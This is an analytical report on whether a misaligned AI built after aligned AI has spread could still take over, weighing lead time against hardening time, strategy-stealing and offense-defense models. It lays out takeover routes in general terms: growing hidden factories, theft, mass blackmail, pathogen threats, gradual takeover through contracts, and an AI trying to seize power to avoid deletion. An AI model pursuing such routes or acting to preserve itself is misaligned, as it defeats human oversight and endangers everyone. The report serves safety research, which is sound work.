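# Could a misaligned AI still take over after aligned AI has transformed the world?

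## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence concerns whether the developers of the first very powerful system can make it do what they intend, and what follows if they fail. This report is about what could happen if they succeed. Suppose the first powerful AI systems are safe, and companies and governments change the world a great deal by using them nearly everywhere. The know-how and chips for building such systems keep spreading, and some time later a careless or hostile developer builds, steals or downloads an unsafe one. Could that system still take control of humanity's future, or would the world be defended well enough to stop it?

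AI safety researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement is about timing. Some expect that by the time a misaligned AI appears, aligned AIs will have repaired the world's software, guarded against engineered diseases and taken the jobs and resources it would need to grow. Others think these defences will take longer than the aligned AIs' head start, or that the misaligned AI will differ too much from earlier AIs for the defences to work against it.

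### Alignment, takeover and hardening

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues other goals. Paul Christiano, who researches this problem, described an aligned system in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, not its competence or virtue, so an aligned system can still fail at a task or serve a criminal. A careless developer may end up with an AI whose goals nobody chose, while a hostile developer may have one that follows orders, at least until the developer loses control of it.

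*Takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A ruinous cyberattack or a pandemic that kills millions counts only if AI systems end up in charge afterwards. A dictator who rules through obedient AI systems does not count. Takeover does not require an AI far cleverer than people. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that systems of roughly human ability would be dangerous enough if they outnumbered people, held more resources and coordinated against them.

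*Hardening* means taking steps in advance to make the world harder to attack, such as fixing software, filtering air, watching for new pathogens or strengthening institutions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses a related term, adaptation, for reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given degree. It sorts adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy it afterwards. Its worked examples include election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer the word resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

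Hardening is narrower than either because it excludes remedies after the fact, which are of little use once control is permanently lost. In Kapoor and Narayanan's own example, attackers had the upper hand for a while when the first internet worms spread, and fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping and search sites offline. Defenders recovered through better browsers, automated testing, rewards for people who reported flaws, and faster *patching* (changing software to remove security flaws). The delay cost billions of dollars, but defenders could still add these protections afterward, which they could not do after a successful takeover.

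### Lead time against hardening time

A *late entrant* is a powerful AI system, or its developer, that arrives after aligned systems of similar ability are already in wide use. Whether the world has defenses against it by then depends on two spans of time. *Lead time* runs from the first aligned system of a given ability to the first uncontrolled system of the same ability. *Hardening time* is the time needed to find, build and install the defenses that would stop a system of that ability.

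The test is a comparison of the two. Write L(a) for the lead time at a level of ability a, and H(r, a) for the time needed to defend a particular route to takeover, r, against a system of that ability. The route closes in time if

H(r, a) < L(a).

A misaligned AI needs only one route that works, so the inequality has to hold for every route that would be enough by itself, including the one with the slowest defense. However, a route usually has several steps, such as breaking into computers, raising money and then getting a laboratory to make something, and defenders can block the whole route by blocking any one step the AI can't skip or replace.

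The test can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an aligned system needs one month to find the serious flaws in hospital software, engineers need two months to write and check the fixes, and hospitals need nine months to install them. Hardening time is then twelve months. If the lead is eight months, the route through hospital computers is still open when an uncontrolled system arrives. An AI that finds flaws ten times as fast reduces the total only to about eleven months, because finding them took just one month to begin with. The rest of the argument depends a good deal on how much of real hardening time goes to slow steps like installation, and on whether aligned AI can shorten those too.

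The length of the lead, the other side of the inequality, is just as easy to misjudge. If rivals have to build a system from scratch, the lead lasts as long as that takes, but if someone steals the leader's model on the day its training ends, there is no lead, even if every other developer is far behind. With an *open-weight* model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the lead can end soon after release, once someone removes whatever kept the model aligned, and nobody can recall the copies.

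Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes something close to this comparison in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that reaching a fixed level of AI performance gets much cheaper after someone first reaches it, so trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently will fail. Society instead gets an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions, offered as a sketch rather than expert advice, include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and working toward a universal flu vaccine.

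Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be well before anyone has it. This suggests correcting the simple test to include the extra time gained when hardening begins on a forecast. She says people can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting it sooner.

But Toner says explicitly that her argument covers people misusing AI, not takeover by AI. She is much less confident that adapting over time would work against takeover, because societies have long experience with powerful new tools reaching people who would misuse them, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also accepts that the buffer may be too short even for misuse. The test above goes beyond her claims by applying the comparison to takeover, and the comparison works better for some late entrants than for others.

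### Three late entrants

The easiest case is a late entrant that only matches the early systems. It can find the same flaws and design the same pathogens that they could. The test applies as written here, because the defenders have had equally capable systems throughout the lead and could have used them to look for the same openings. If they closed the openings they found, the late entrant has to find one they missed.

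A late entrant might instead far surpass the aligned systems because its developer found a better way to train AI. The aligned systems may have had a long lead at the old level of ability, but the uncontrolled system would be the first to reach the new level. Defenses built against weaker attackers would then have to hold against a stronger one. Some might, such as a filter that removes particles from the air regardless of who designed the pathogen. Defenses that depend on finding every flaw before an attacker does seem less reliable. The aligned systems might also adopt the new method quickly, in which case the danger would lie in the period before they did.

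The remaining case is a late entrant that is weaker than the aligned systems but willing to do things they refuse to do, such as lying, extortion or releasing a pathogen. Its developer may have removed any restraints it had. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a version in which humans give the order. Many groups control powerful AI that obeys them, and the first to attack probably wins, by hiding while its system improves itself at an accelerating rate. Herd expects vicious people to attack while better people are still hoping for peace, and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round, where nobody gets the chance to punish a betrayal. Herd fears permanent dystopia under human masters as well as extinction, so part of the scenario falls outside this report's definition of takeover. A misaligned AI acting on its own would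 gain the same advantage from moving first.

A weaker system might still attempt a takeover, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons. An AI that wants to survive and expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. In the simplest case, where the system places no value on being shut down, any chance above zero is worth taking. The system may also misjudge its position because it is overconfident or poor at strategy, or it may want less than world control and still do great damage pursuing it. Strong defenses can defeat such a system but may not deter it, so defenders must be ready for attempts that a prudent adversary would never make, including ones that use methods the defenders' own systems refuse to practice.

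### Where the dispute comes from

In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed what would happen once artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and could grow to dangerously superhuman levels. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In the best case, he said, there would be between three months and two years in which only a very few actors had AGI and could agree not to push it that far. After that, too many would hold code that destroys the world if someone turns up its intelligence. Somebody would have to use AGI to prevent this before the period ended, since Yudkowsky knew of no action within unaided human power that would suffice. He called this a *pivotal act*. His stock example was to build self-replicating nanomachines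 that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He was not proposing to do this, but using it to illustrate how powerful and politically unthinkable the real act would have to be. Ngo suggested a less drastic act, using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this would take the AI into more dangerous territory than nanotechnology, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

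Christiano (2022) answered in June of that year with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began with a long list of agreements, among them that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he rejected the pivotal act. He argued that aligned systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up the "free energy", his term for the unexploited opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own. He also objected on political grounds that a laboratory with enough raw power to impose limits on everyone's computers could impose anything else it liked, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary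 policy influence was more likely to work than Yudkowsky allowed.

Other writers take positions in between. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity may need to change course sharply to avoid danger, but proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through many acts. That requires more coordination and less extreme risk-taking. Yudkowsky himself now publicly argues for joint action by governments. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI president Nate Soares calls for unprecedented collective action, and the online resources MIRI staff assembled for the book include work on a draft treaty. The 2021 deadline still matters here because it quantified the lead.

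### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can yet observe whether a misaligned AI could take over after aligned AI has secured the world, because aligned AI has not yet secured it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book names three questions that they leave open and perhaps cannot answer: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. This report's question assumes a favorable answer to the first, and its own answer depends heavily on the other two.

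Each kind of available evidence bears on part of the inequality. Written scenarios cover the whole sequence, but their writers choose how long each stage lasts. Comparisons between leading developers and their followers give estimates of lead time, though a follower's benchmark score is an imperfect guide to what its model could do in an attack. When companies give defenders early access to a strong model, outsiders can see how fast flaws turn up and how fast people fix them, at least in software. Controlled tests pit real models against defended networks, but usually without many aligned systems fighting back. Records of how quickly hospitals, agencies and legislatures put protections in place give evidence about the slow final stage of hardening, but only for people who did not have very capable AI to help them. A late entrant that surpasses its predecessors is the hardest to study, because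 no experiment can include a method that nobody has found.

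## The argument that an early aligned lead closes the door

Those who expect aligned AI to prevent a later misaligned AI from taking over give four main reasons. Aligned systems will already have taken the opportunities it would need to grow. They will have built an economy far too large for it to beat. They will discover any new means of destruction first, in time to ban it. And they can themselves use any plan it comes up with. Each reason can be accepted without the others. Most of them come from blog posts and comments, whose writers were answering one another and never set out a joint position.

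A commenter under *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* points out that whether aligned systems can stop every unsafe one built later depends partly on how well aligned they are. People might trust an AI to answer their questions long before they would trust it to run a police force, and most of the optimistic case requires AI that can be trusted with policing. *Success without dignity*, which is sympathetic to that case and draws heavily on conversations with Christiano, argues that aligned AI of roughly human level would probably transform the world so much that almost any outcome would still be possible.

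### Using up the free energy

Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act was for aligned systems to use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI could otherwise exploit. He gave examples in the discussion of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Aligned AIs would take the jobs that a misaligned one could have done. Computers would become very hard to hack, either through better defenses or, at worst, because some aligned AI would quickly break into any machine left vulnerable. Armies and police forces would be well enough equipped that a misaligned AI had no significant advantage over them. AI systems would also help people negotiate and enforce agreements limiting access to destructive technologies, including powerful AI.

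The argument depends on AI improving gradually. Christiano expects that before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have hugely advanced human research. Each generation of aligned AI then uses up opportunities that the next generation of misaligned AI could have exploited. If capabilities jump instead, many of those opportunities remain when the stronger system arrives. But in the same post, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the world may respond to the danger in a totally unproductive way, and that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

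Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* considers the same idea from the attacker's side. It argues that a powerful AI could do nothing of interest from a data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and might not do much better in seventeenth-century London. The essay attributes the danger to a connected society in which an AI can rent computing power more or less anonymously and pass for a human online. People can change those conditions, and with them the odds in a conflict with AI. The essay suggests that doing so might be more tractable than alignment.

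One reader of Christiano's examples liked the general idea, since a misaligned AI can make less money in a more efficient stock market and can't steal a more secure computer. But the reader was still worried for three reasons.

One objection is that an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest point. Suppose a warehouse has a hundred doors and the owner locks ninety-five of them. A burglar who tries one door at random gets in one time in twenty, but one who checks them all gets in every time. General improvements in security therefore protect much less against an AI that searches for gaps than against accidents or lazy criminals.

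The reader also pointed out that states prepare for attacks their rivals might want to make. Great powers spy on each other, which gives them a reason to improve computer security. None of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their rivalry won't necessarily produce good defenses against one. This seems the most damaging of the three, because it identifies which free energy will be left over. Companies and governments will use up an opportunity if they benefit from it, even if nobody is thinking about AI takeover. Opportunities that only a misaligned AI would want to exploit will remain unless somebody deliberately closes them.

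The last worry was that a sophisticated economy can be fragile. Much of a modern economy's sophistication serves to raise returns in peacetime, through centralized production and long supply chains, and this can make it easier to disrupt. An economy full of aligned AI might still be easy to disrupt, even if it left few jobs for a misaligned AI that arrived late.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that aligned systems will probably take only the legal opportunities, which leaves theft mostly open to misaligned ones. Theft can be very profitable. An AI willing to rob banks, break into data centers and trade on the dark web could support itself without competition from law-abiding AIs, and it may not need a large economic footprint for a takeover. The law also gets in the way of Christiano's worst case for computer security, because a private security firm's AI might have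 few legal options outside its clients' own servers and so couldn't break into every vulnerable machine on the internet first. Governments could change the law, but then aligned AIs would have permission to enter everyone's computers, which many people would find alarming.

### Outgrowing the late entrant

Otto (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, argued that aligning one powerful AI does little for humanity's survival if someone can still build a misaligned one. Otto saw three ways to prevent that: a pivotal act, lasting regulation of hardware or data, or aligned AIs that can protect people indefinitely. Otto expected offense to beat defense and therefore argued that regulation should come first.

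A commenter thought Otto had dismissed the defenders far too quickly. The commenter argued that AI aligned well enough to do AI research and operate industry and security forces could push technology to its limits, and then use unclaimed resources in space to build an industrial base. A later AI might catch up technically and still lose because it owned so much less. The commenter noted that building in space would not violate any state's sovereignty, although it might break the Outer Space Treaty unless governments revised it.

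The commenter then argued that physical barriers, detection and sterilization would completely stop engineered diseases. Defenders with vast wealth, the commenter added, would very probably find any *zero-day* (a software flaw unknown to the software's makers and users) that a poor attacker could find. Even nuclear weapons would no longer deter defenders who had millions of drones and interceptors for each attempted attack.

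A misaligned AI that arrives late is unlikely to succeed, even if the aligned side has no factories in space. It starts with whatever its developer owns plus whatever it can steal, while everyone else has the rest of the world economy. Growth matters because it makes expensive defenses affordable, such as filtering the air in every building or building millions of interceptors. The amount of growth before the misaligned AI arrives depends on the length of the lead and the speed of growth. For illustration, if industry doubles every year, a two-year lead multiplies it by four. If it doubles every two months, the same lead multiplies it by about four thousand. The argument from resources is overwhelming if growth is that fast, but fairly modest if industry doubles only once a year.

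Otto replied that an aligned AI must answer to humans, who may not want it to spread through space. Most people would be frightened to see something deeply alien and more powerful than themselves do this, whatever technology companies said about its values. Their instinct would be to limit its power. Persuading the public and its leaders could take a long time, if anyone managed it at all, and an AI aligned to people has to take those feelings seriously.

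The commenter answered that rivalry between states would force governments to act. Such explosive growth could soon let one country safely disarm its rivals unless they matched or stopped it. AI developers would be able to show this to governments, which would then have to either hold back under agreements they could verify or trust, or expand quickly themselves. The commenter conceded that if the agreements failed, every remaining option would look scary and abrupt.

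I think this is a good answer to the claim that people would simply refuse, but it makes the resource argument less reassuring. The same growth that shuts out a late entrant also threatens every state that falls behind, and a state that expects to be disarmed has a reason to act first. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* makes a related criticism of speeding up defensive technology. It argues that doing so brings its own risks and is unlikely to do much about great powers, and it favors putting more effort into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate risks and neutralize threats.

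The appeal to rivalry is no answer to another of Otto's objections, that an AI might become able to take over the world before any AI can build a large industrial base in space. In that case the dangerous period starts while the aligned side is still working with roughly today's factories, power stations and hospitals.

### Finding new dangers first

A larger economy helps only if enough defense can offset a given amount of offense. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one participant accuses another of assuming that the ratio between them is infinite, meaning that no amount of defense would be enough, and sees no reason why it should be. The objection seems right for most weapons, but a single exception would undo the resource argument, because a tiny late entrant could use that weapon against a civilization of any size.

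Otto's commenter also addressed this case, using the example of *vacuum collapse*, a speculative physical process in which empty space changes state and destroys everything the change reaches. The commenter argued that if a small actor could trigger something like that, the vast civilization would find out first. It could then negotiate a treaty that AI systems would enforce or, if negotiations failed, safely impose a ban.

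The claim about discovery is plausible under simple assumptions. If the chance of making a discovery is proportional to research effort, and the civilization does 999 times as much research as the late entrant, then the late entrant makes the discovery first one time in a thousand. The civilization's head start lowers that chance further. But this assumes that both are researching the same things. A cautious civilization may avoid research into ways of destroying everything, and its aligned systems may refuse to help with it. A misaligned AI has no such scruples and could put all its effort into that research.

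A civilization that finds the danger first must also stop everyone else from using it. It has to decide whom to tell and how fast to act. A ban must then hold against anyone able to break it, which is easiest when breaking it takes a rare material or a huge factory. If it takes only an AI of a certain ability, the ban gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and inspections must become more intrusive to reach smaller and smaller groups.

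On this point, the commenter and Otto disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Otto wants regulation because offense may win, and the commenter, who expects defense to win, would still fall back on a ban wherever it doesn't. They disagree about whether the ban has to come before aligned AI has made its enforcers powerful, and about how to persuade governments to adopt it. The commenter thinks the main obstacle to a measure as extreme as a ban is doubt about how likely AI is to be misaligned, so research that demonstrated a high risk would help a great deal. In Otto's experience of public debate, people readily believe that AI is misaligned with them but find it harder to believe that it could take over soon.

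### Copying the attacker's strategy

In a two-player game where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too, and both players would win, which is impossible. This property is called strategy-stealing.

Christiano (2019) applied the term "strategy-stealing" to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. For example, if a misaligned AI would invest in chip factories, aligned AIs can do the same for their owners. Each side's influence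 then ends up roughly proportional to the resources it started with. One participant in the discussion concluded that if someone later builds a misaligned AI by mistake, or a malicious group builds one that obeys it, the result is basically fine as long as they don't start with too many resources.

Christiano did not assert that the assumption is true. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his alignment proposals, pointed out that Christiano seemed to be recommending it as a goal. Christiano replied that he had written it as a premise for other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal of making it true.

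Wei Dai doubted this argument because people make mistakes. An AI that respects its user's wishes and accepts correction will also defer to the user's errors. It may then do much worse for the user than an AI that correctly understood the user's real goals and planned for them with superhuman skill, especially if misaligned AIs are around to exploit those errors. Some good strategies may also be too subtle for the user to understand, so the user would not let the aligned AI copy them.

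Christiano answered that the user needn't understand the strategy. The user would say something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", and the AI would work out which resources were worth having, with access to everything a misaligned AI would know about that. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described AIs with much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Narrow instructions make an AI safer but less competitive than broad ones do, and Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's argument assumed narrow instructions when discussing safety and broad ones when discussing competitiveness. Christiano said the narrow cases were components used in training a more capable system. Another participant, riceissa, then counted six senses in which a preference could be short-term or long-term.

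Christiano himself admitted several ways the assumption could fail. Good plans for shaping the far future might not translate into plans for gaining flexible influence. Humans may care less about the long run than a misaligned AI does, which would give the AI a one-time advantage, though he did not think this would change the basic dynamics. He particularly worried that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged in the original post. This failure matters a good deal for a late entrant, whose main handicap is starting small, because enough willing customers, investors or followers would remove that handicap without any break-ins.

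The comparison with games also fails because the two sides don't have the same moves. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, an aligned AI whose owners are liable for its conduct can't spread to every server it manages to hack, or hire people with stolen money. It does have open access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which may or may not make up the difference. Some strategies are also useless to copy. A misaligned AI that runs on computers can threaten to release a pathogen and survive if it carries out the threat, while humans who made the same threat would endanger themselves. Strategy-stealing works well in competition over wealth and influence, where a late entrant with one percent of the resources ends up with about one percent of the future, but badly against an attacker that can gain by destroying things its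 opponents need and it doesn't.

### When both sides get stronger

Each of these claims assumes that more capable AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of when that happens. They examined how well an attacker can expect to do as both sides put more into a conflict while the ratio of their efforts stays the same.

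Their model of software flaws starts with N flaws in the defender's systems. The attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, in units that each find one flaw on average. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. The expected number of useful flaws, S, is therefore the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed:

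S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws, the formula gives these results for a defender who matches the attacker's effort, and for one who reached eight units in advance and then stopped:

| Attacker's effort | Useful flaws, defender matches the attacker | Useful flaws, defender stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

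When the attacker and defender increase their effort together, the attacker does better until each has found half the flaws, and then does worse until there are none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more that the defender has missed. Later the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for an invading army, which can concentrate its troops against gaps in a thinly held border until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole line.

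The order of events makes a large difference. If a new AI tool reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, both start at the top of the table and the world must pass through the bad middle rows. If defenders have the tool to themselves for long enough, they can get through those rows before any attacker starts. This is the best formal support I know of for the idea that a lead closes the door. If defenders stop early, however, the late entrant in the right-hand column eventually finds both of the flaws they left, and one may be enough for a takeover.

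The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which ignores the time needed to write and install a patch. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, whereas a world transformed by AI would constantly produce new software. The model has only one round, so the head start in the table is my use of the formula and not a case that Garfinkel and Dafoe worked out. They suspect that more rounds would leave the basic pattern alone, but had not explored this in depth. A plain-language version in War on the Rocks says without qualification that the defender will eventually discover every flaw. In the full paper, the long-run advantage depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than new ones appear.

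Nor does every kind of conflict follow the pattern. It appears if a fully prepared defender wins at each point of attack, if the defender can afford to prepare every point, if the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and if the attacker fails overall when it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about preparing every point. In the case they analyze, a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and each interceptor has some chance P of stopping its target. Each missile that gets past them has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

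S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.9 and Q is 1, one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and a hundred get through when each side fires a thousand, so increasing both sides' missiles equally favors the attacker.

Under the resource argument, the defender could overcome this by vastly outnumbering the attacker. If the defender fired twenty interceptors at each missile, each with only an even chance of success, about one missile in a million would get through. It is doubtful that anyone could use interceptors this way, however. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought a solid wall of them implausible because large numbers of interceptors get in one another's way and can collide. They considered saturation more likely, though far from certain, with defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate. They left attacks with pathogens for future work.

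For software, they thought the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. Greater effort on both sides helps attackers at first, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because their tools have probably already found whatever an attacker's tool finds. This overlap helps against a late entrant that resembles the aligned systems. But one built by a new method might search differently and find flaws that years of work by similar aligned systems had missed.

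## The argument that a late entrant could still succeed

The optimistic case depends heavily on a late entrant having far fewer resources than everyone else. Most of its critics accept that a misaligned AI that arrived late would start with less, but they doubt that it would need to match its opponents. It might be trained with a better method and have none of the disadvantages that come with alignment. It could also devote everything it had to attack, ignore the law, grow in secret, and destroy things it could never control.

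### Differences in ability and effort

A new training method is the most serious of these differences, because it could make a small developer's AI more capable than any established one. If that AI found a kind of flaw that nobody had looked for, then in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers and defenders would both start again from zero and pass once more through the stage that favors attackers.

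Established developers would still own most of the world's chips and could probably overtake the newcomer once they learned its method. The newcomer's chances therefore depend heavily on how fast it improves before then. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one participant gave perhaps a 55 percent chance that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. The same participant thought people might still have time to win a war against an AI that went from the level of a brilliant human scientist to superintelligence in six months.

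Developers who rush to copy a rival's breakthrough could end up with a misaligned AI themselves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions that could make them fail. In one technique, a weaker AI supervises the training of a stronger one. After a large jump in ability, the weaker AI may be too far behind to give useful feedback.

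Aligning a system can also take extra time or money, or make the system perform worse. These drawbacks are called the *alignment tax*, and a reckless developer can refuse to accept them. Some techniques have almost no alignment tax. Training an AI on people's ratings of its answers, for example, also makes it more useful, so companies would do it anyway. But Dung and Mai find that the techniques with a low tax tend to fail under the same conditions, and that the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses have the highest tax. One is to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. The other is to build up an AI's abilities from tasks that a human has split into simpler pieces.

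If safety measures made aligned systems ten or twenty percent less effective, that would hardly help a late entrant with a thousandth of its opponents' resources. The measures would help it much more if they prevented aligned systems from ever acting without a person's approval, because those systems would then have to wait for people during a fast attack.

The late entrant can also concentrate its effort. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak divides the world's computing power into what attackers use, what defenders use, and what everyone else uses to make money. He thinks people can survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as defenders have far more of it than attackers. His example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but might have ruled the world two hundred years ago if it had had its current weapons then.

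The comparison should count only the resources that go into defense. Suppose the aligned side has a thousand times as much computing power as the late entrant and uses two percent of it for defense, which is still twenty times what the attacker has. If defenders divide that equally among twenty possible routes to takeover, and the attacker puts everything into one, the two sides have equal computing power on that route. Defenders can do better by sharing work between routes and by moving resources quickly once they see an attack. Barak wants a fixed and fairly high share of computing power to go to safety at all times, which would also help by keeping more resources in defense.

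### Striking first from hiding

Seth Herd argues that the first to attack probably wins, which depends on the attacker being able to grow undetected. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he accepts that aligned AI might make networks more secure, but thinks an attacker could bypass them. Its AI could hide, set up factories that build more factories, and use them to make itself more intelligent and to develop weapons until it had one that would work. If ordinary factories were too easy to find, the AI could build them underground or far from Earth.

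A commenter replied that both sides can grow exponentially. If everyone's industry doubles at the same rate, an attacker that starts a thousand times smaller stays a thousand times smaller, and it would need about ten more doublings than its opponents to catch up. The commenter accepted that biotechnology might favor attackers strongly enough to overcome such a gap, but saw little reason to think that every other field did.

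Herd answered that the two sides probably wouldn't start growing at the same time. Decent people would hesitate to turn the Moon over to military production, let alone the Earth, but the worst people wouldn't. He also thought that physics makes attack easier than defense, since it is fairly easy to release a lot of energy in a chosen place and very hard to build anything that can withstand a nuclear bomb. But he conceded that the balance between attack and defense is unknown.

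Herd's answer brings the dispute back to the last section's question of whether people would let aligned AI expand as fast as it could. Exponential growth helps a late entrant only if the aligned side has chosen to grow slowly or has stopped. A society that limits its own AI for good reasons may therefore give a hidden rival time to catch up.

Staying hidden is also harder than Herd's description suggests. An intruder has to avoid notice at every step, a problem security specialists sometimes call the intruder's dilemma. If an attempt takes ten steps and defenders have a one-in-five chance of noticing each, it has about an 11 percent chance of going unnoticed throughout. Bigger projects also leave more traces. A hidden industry large enough to threaten the world would need a great deal of power and materials, and would give off a lot of heat. But noticing it helps only if the defenders can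 still stop it, and a distant or well-protected factory might be out of reach by then.

Another reader of Herd's post saw a contradiction in it. If whoever attacks first wins, whoever has aligned AI first could easily carry out a pivotal act and stop anyone else from building a rival. If a pivotal act is too hard, a later attacker can't secure its victory either. Herd agreed that both would take the same abilities, but he expected ethical people to hold back and let somebody worse move first.

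Another commenter listed reasons to expect AI companies and governments to hesitate to carry out a pivotal act to stop rival projects. Such an act is illegal, since it means breaking into other people's computers and perhaps hurting someone. AI companies have mostly obeyed the law and have shown no sign of planning one. Governments are more likely to act, but the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet atomic bomb project. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80 percent confident that the US government would block every rival project in time.

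Two days after posting, Herd changed his mind and decided that the first groups with such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits. He also thought that a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a while, as nine nuclear states have so far. So the argument for a winning first strike applies mainly if powerful AI has spread to many groups and nobody is watching them closely. Even Herd expects a late entrant to have much less of a chance if only a few watchful governments have such AI.

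### Sudden attacks, gradual takeovers and the law

An AI might attack during its development or soon after, before anyone depends on it. It might be brilliant at hacking but only ordinary at strategy. It could attack power grids, banks and communications, try to get someone to make a known pathogen, or blackmail people on a large scale, aiming to cause enough chaos that it could survive and then gather resources. In a gradual takeover, the AI would instead work well for its owners, spread through companies and perhaps government, and acquire factories and robots. It would move openly against people only when they could no longer resist.

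Hardening works much better against a sudden attack than against a gradual takeover. Secure software, backup communications and stocks of protective equipment all help in a sudden attack, and defenders don't have to know in advance which AI will launch it. A gradual takeover gets around many of these protections because people willingly give the AI access.

The law limits defenders most when a misaligned AI gains power gradually. Police can usually act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own country. An army can act abroad, but doing so may start a war, and it is normally not allowed to act against its own country's citizens. A secret service has more freedom but can cause an international crisis if someone exposes what it has done. A misaligned AI that gains power through contracts, investments and persuasion may do nothing illegal until it is too strong to stop.

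Much also depends on the AI's owner. An owner who has lost control of a system will probably welcome help shutting it down. But some owners may not believe their AI is dangerous, and a few may want it to rule because they think it would govern better than people do. Defenders would then have to act against the wishes of someone with a legal right to run the AI.

Governments can change these rules. Barak points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic they acted quickly and imposed harsh restrictions on their own citizens. His example shows that emergency powers are possible, but governments imposed those restrictions when people were already dying of a disease that doctors could test for. Similar restrictions on a profitable company whose AI had not yet hurt anyone would be much harder to justify.

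### One open route or several barriers

A critic of Barak's post expected superintelligent systems to produce about a hundred years of technological progress in five years. Many of the new technologies would be deadly, and aligned AIs would have to find a defense against each in time. The critic's list of existing and possible dangers included nuclear weapons, mirror bacteria (microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize) and self-replicating nanobots. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with some very close calls.

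The critic worried about the number of separate problems and the short time available for each, but did not claim that defense was impossible in principle. People in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid that was a few years away, but a more advanced civilization could have. The critic also asked readers whether the argument put too heavy a burden of proof on the optimists.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of problems matters. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to takeover, any of which would be enough, and defenders close each with probability 0.99. The chance that at least one stays open is

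1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

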